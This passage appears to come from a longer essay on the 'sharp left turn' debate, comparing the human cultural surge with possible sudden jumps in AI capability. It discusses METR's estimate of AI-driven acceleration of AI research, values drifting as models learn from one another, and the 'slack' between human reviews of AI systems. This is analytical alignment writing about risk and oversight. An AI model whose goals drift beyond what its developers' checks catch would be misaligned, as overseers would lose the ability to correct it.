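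He illustrates the difference with a fantasy world in which a human ancestor can cast a spell by repeating one exact string of 128 bits, about as much information as 16 typed characters. The spell gives a 50 per cent advantage in fitness. Any talking animal could transmit the string, but there are more than 10^38 possible strings, and a nearly correct one does nothing. The ancestors would have been able to transmit the string for ages before somebody found it, and their fitness would then have jumped suddenly. If human culture began like this, measuring how much information passes between generations would not have helped predict the jump.

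Nobody has found such a string in human history, and the genetic evidence makes a single decisive step look unlikely. But Kulveit needs only to show that Pope has not ruled it out. Pope's conclusion is conditional on our understanding what caused the human surge, and people disagree about which innovation mattered most, as *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* notes in discussing Kulveit. Pope later said that untapped learning was necessary but not sufficient for the surge. This claim is easier to defend, but it makes it harder to argue that AI lacks whatever else was needed.

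### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, objects that cultural progress requires selection and open-ended accumulation as well as the spread of new ideas. Some of the selection can come from outside evidence, such as a bridge falling down, but people also judge whether an idea is coherent before anyone tests it. In Byrnes's example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data.

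In early 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models lacked this combination. A model could detect a mistake during a conversation but could not remove it from its permanent memory. Kulveit had similarly observed in 2023 that GPT-4 did not retain new information from one chat to the next. This loss is more like an animal's knowledge dying with it than Pope allows, and it suggests that AI systems may also waste some learning that could be recovered.

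Byrnes also wrote that no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, and warned that this might soon be out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes*, 2026).

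Claude needed months of expert guidance to do the work, but other results needed much less help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean with near certainty. Pope classes it with chess for this reason, and says that most important fields have no such check. But the Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, and nobody could find a proof of that length just by trying random steps and checking them. Alpöge and Claude must have judged which ideas were promising long before the checker could confirm them. It is less clear how well AI systems judge ideas in law or military strategy, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

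The proof also resembles a causally opaque technique. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Others can still build on the result, just as cooks can use a manioc recipe they don't understand.

### Was natural selection aiming at something else?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, has another reason to expect steadier progress in AI. Ngo quotes him in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving more offspring, not for being good at technology or accumulating culture. An individual gains little by passing knowledge on, even if the group would benefit. Simple changes that would make an ape much better at culture could therefore go unused for millions of years, and the apes' power would jump when selection finally favoured them. AI developers continually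 select for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to rise more evenly.

This fits the finding that culture is hard to start, because traits for copying complicated techniques bring little benefit when there are none to copy. Ngo is less sure. The argument holds only if some simple changes would greatly improve an animal's culture and AI developers keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement. He gives the first condition a 50 per cent chance and the second 30 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 per cent, though Ngo stresses that his numbers are very rough.

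One of his doubts is that better culture may not have been useful to apes until their other abilities had improved. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90 to 95 per cent, the skill survives being copied 20 times on average instead of ten. Gradual improvement in memory or attention could then make culture suddenly worthwhile, and something similar could happen in AI. He also thinks developers overlook improvements. Many AI researchers lost interest in neural networks, the basis of today's models, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Christiano could answer that people who test their systems for usefulness will at least notice an improvement when they find one by chance, whereas natural selection could not pick out improvements in culture.

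Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in 2021. Yudkowsky takes the human case to show that a small change in brain design can make an animal capable across a huge range of tasks. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of what is in a human brain but nowhere near 10 per cent of our impact. In his account, brains that selection had shaped for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could eventually build nuclear plants with the help of "added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware".

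That added technology is largely what other writers call culture. If culture accounts for most of the gap in impact, the small change in design did not produce the nuclear plant by itself, and the size of that gap is weak evidence about the size of the gap between the brains. But Yudkowsky is right that the brain had to be general enough to use what culture supplied. Apes raised in human homes had access to much of that culture and never acquired the knowledge of an ordinary ten-year-old.

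### Models that start with human culture

Chimpanzees lacked both the skills to learn from others and a large body of knowledge to learn. Each lack reinforced the other, so there was much to gain once the skills and the knowledge began to grow. But developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing from the start, so the models should improve steadily as they get better at using that existing knowledge, without a sudden moment when culture becomes available.

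This is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the early part of the human surge, but a weaker reason to expect steady progress afterwards, because the stock of culture is no longer fixed once AI systems add much to it themselves. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that they have begun to do so. Human text is also an incomplete record of culture. Hunters and weavers pass on much of what they know by demonstration, and models may have to acquire that knowledge from something other than text.

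### AI that speeds up AI research

Pope thought AI systems might improve quickly by contributing to AI research or by seeking out new training data. He expected either route to produce a less abrupt change than the surge in human power, since neither would suddenly introduce a process many thousands of times faster than the one before.

The best evidence on the first comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the measured figure as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to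 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

Pope expected a sharp upward bend in progress when AI contributes more to research than people do. If the old pace of 1 counts as human work, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase to 1.9, AI supplies about 38 per cent of current progress. By this crude count, Anthropic has not reached the bend.

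A doubling is far short of a factor of 100,000, which would take nearly 17 doublings. So far, events fit both Pope's expectation of a less abrupt change and Mowshowitz's expectation that AI would take over research in stages and still transform the world within years. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. We can't tell from one doubling whether the pace will level off or keep rising, just as an observer of early farmers could not have predicted the Industrial Revolution.

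### Where culture belongs among the loops

Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what culture is. It can be seen as part of the inner loop, one more thing that a powerful learning brain does. It can also be seen as a link between inner loops that carries what one brain has learned to the next. Or it can be seen as a third optimizer, alongside genes and brains, that keeps the ideas that spread best.

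| Culture as | What drove the surge | What to look for in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the inner loop | Brains general enough to learn almost anything | A model that masters fields far outside its training |
| A link between inner loops | An end to the loss of learning at death | Learning that AI systems now lose and could start to keep |
| A third optimizer | A new search among ideas, across many brains | Many AI systems that copy, alter and build on one another's output |

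Soares's analogy works best if culture is part of the inner loop. That position is the hardest to reconcile with the Polar Inuit, who lost and regained important technology while their brains presumably stayed the same. Pope's view of culture as a link explains their case well. It doesn't explain how a technique can improve when nobody who passes it on understands it, but Kulveit's view of culture as a third optimizer does. When people copy the bow that shoots farthest, comparing bows partly replaces the reasoning they would otherwise need.

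Culture can be both a link and an optimizer, since selection among ideas depends on people passing them on. An AI developer who thinks only about links would monitor how much each model retains, but one who worries about a third optimizer would also monitor what happens when thousands of models exchange notes, because the notes that spread most may not be the ones any model or developer would have chosen.

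### Drift in values

A population's capabilities and wants can change independently. A tribe that adopts a better bow may still want to hunt the same animals, and a religious movement that praises celibacy can reduce births without inventing any tools. So even a complete explanation of how fast human capability grew would not explain why humans came to behave in ways that don't increase their reproductive fitness.

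Pope denies that this divergence is a warning about AI. Soares says that evolution trained humans in one environment and they misbehaved when they moved to another. Pope says that each person's brain learns afresh from the surroundings it grows up in, so modern people are the product of new training runs on different data and unsurprisingly want different things. Mowshowitz accepts this description but is not reassured, because developers will also train each new AI on new data, with new methods, and cannot be sure what it will end up wanting.

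Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago and gave them sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. Ev then left them alone. If she returned today, she would find ice cream, video games, contraceptives and drugs that suppress the appetite. Humans still have the drives she gave them, but their growing knowledge has given them options she did not foresee. They corrected their mistaken beliefs through experiment and failure, but nothing corrected their goals in her favour.

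Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, whose replies Byrnes summarises, think Ev should be fairly pleased. They concede that most countries now have too few births to replace their populations, but point out that people still want children and that there are about eight billion humans, compared with at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Byrnes answers that nobody can say what would please Ev, because she is fictional, but that she would be surprised, and AI developers might be surprised in the same way. The history of births partly supports Cannell and Grace. Humans multiplied enormously for most of the surge and began to limit their families only very late in it. This fits the evidence that selection kept pace with culture until cultural change became very fast.

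Mowshowitz suggests a mechanism for this. Groups that discouraged having children, such as monastic orders, used to stay small because a culture had to spread largely through families. Ideas now travel much faster than generations pass, so a way of life can spread widely even if its followers have few children. In this account, culture acts as a third optimizer on values. It can do so even if the drives that selection built have no flaw, as long as ideas win followers faster than they lose them through lower birth rates.

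If the same thing can happen among AI systems, a developer might align each model well in its initial training and still see values shift as models learn from one another's output. Pope himself considered AI systems that refine their own training data the riskier of his two routes to fast progress, since models get their values mostly from data. He worried less about ordinary research advances. He listed eight alignment techniques and 11 recent capability advances, and expected no pair of them to interfere disastrously. Mowshowitz objects that all this evidence comes from systems of similar ability, while the fear is about much more capable ones. METR measures models' abilities rather than their goals, so its results do not settle that dispute.

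Developers can inspect and correct their systems as often as they like, which gives them a large advantage over both Ev and natural selection. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses the term "optimization slack" for the room a learning process has before an outer process corrects it. Natural selection left a whole lifetime of slack, and Ev left 100,000 years. Slack in AI depends on how much changes between checks. If research moves twice as fast and people review it no more often, each review has to cover twice as much change.
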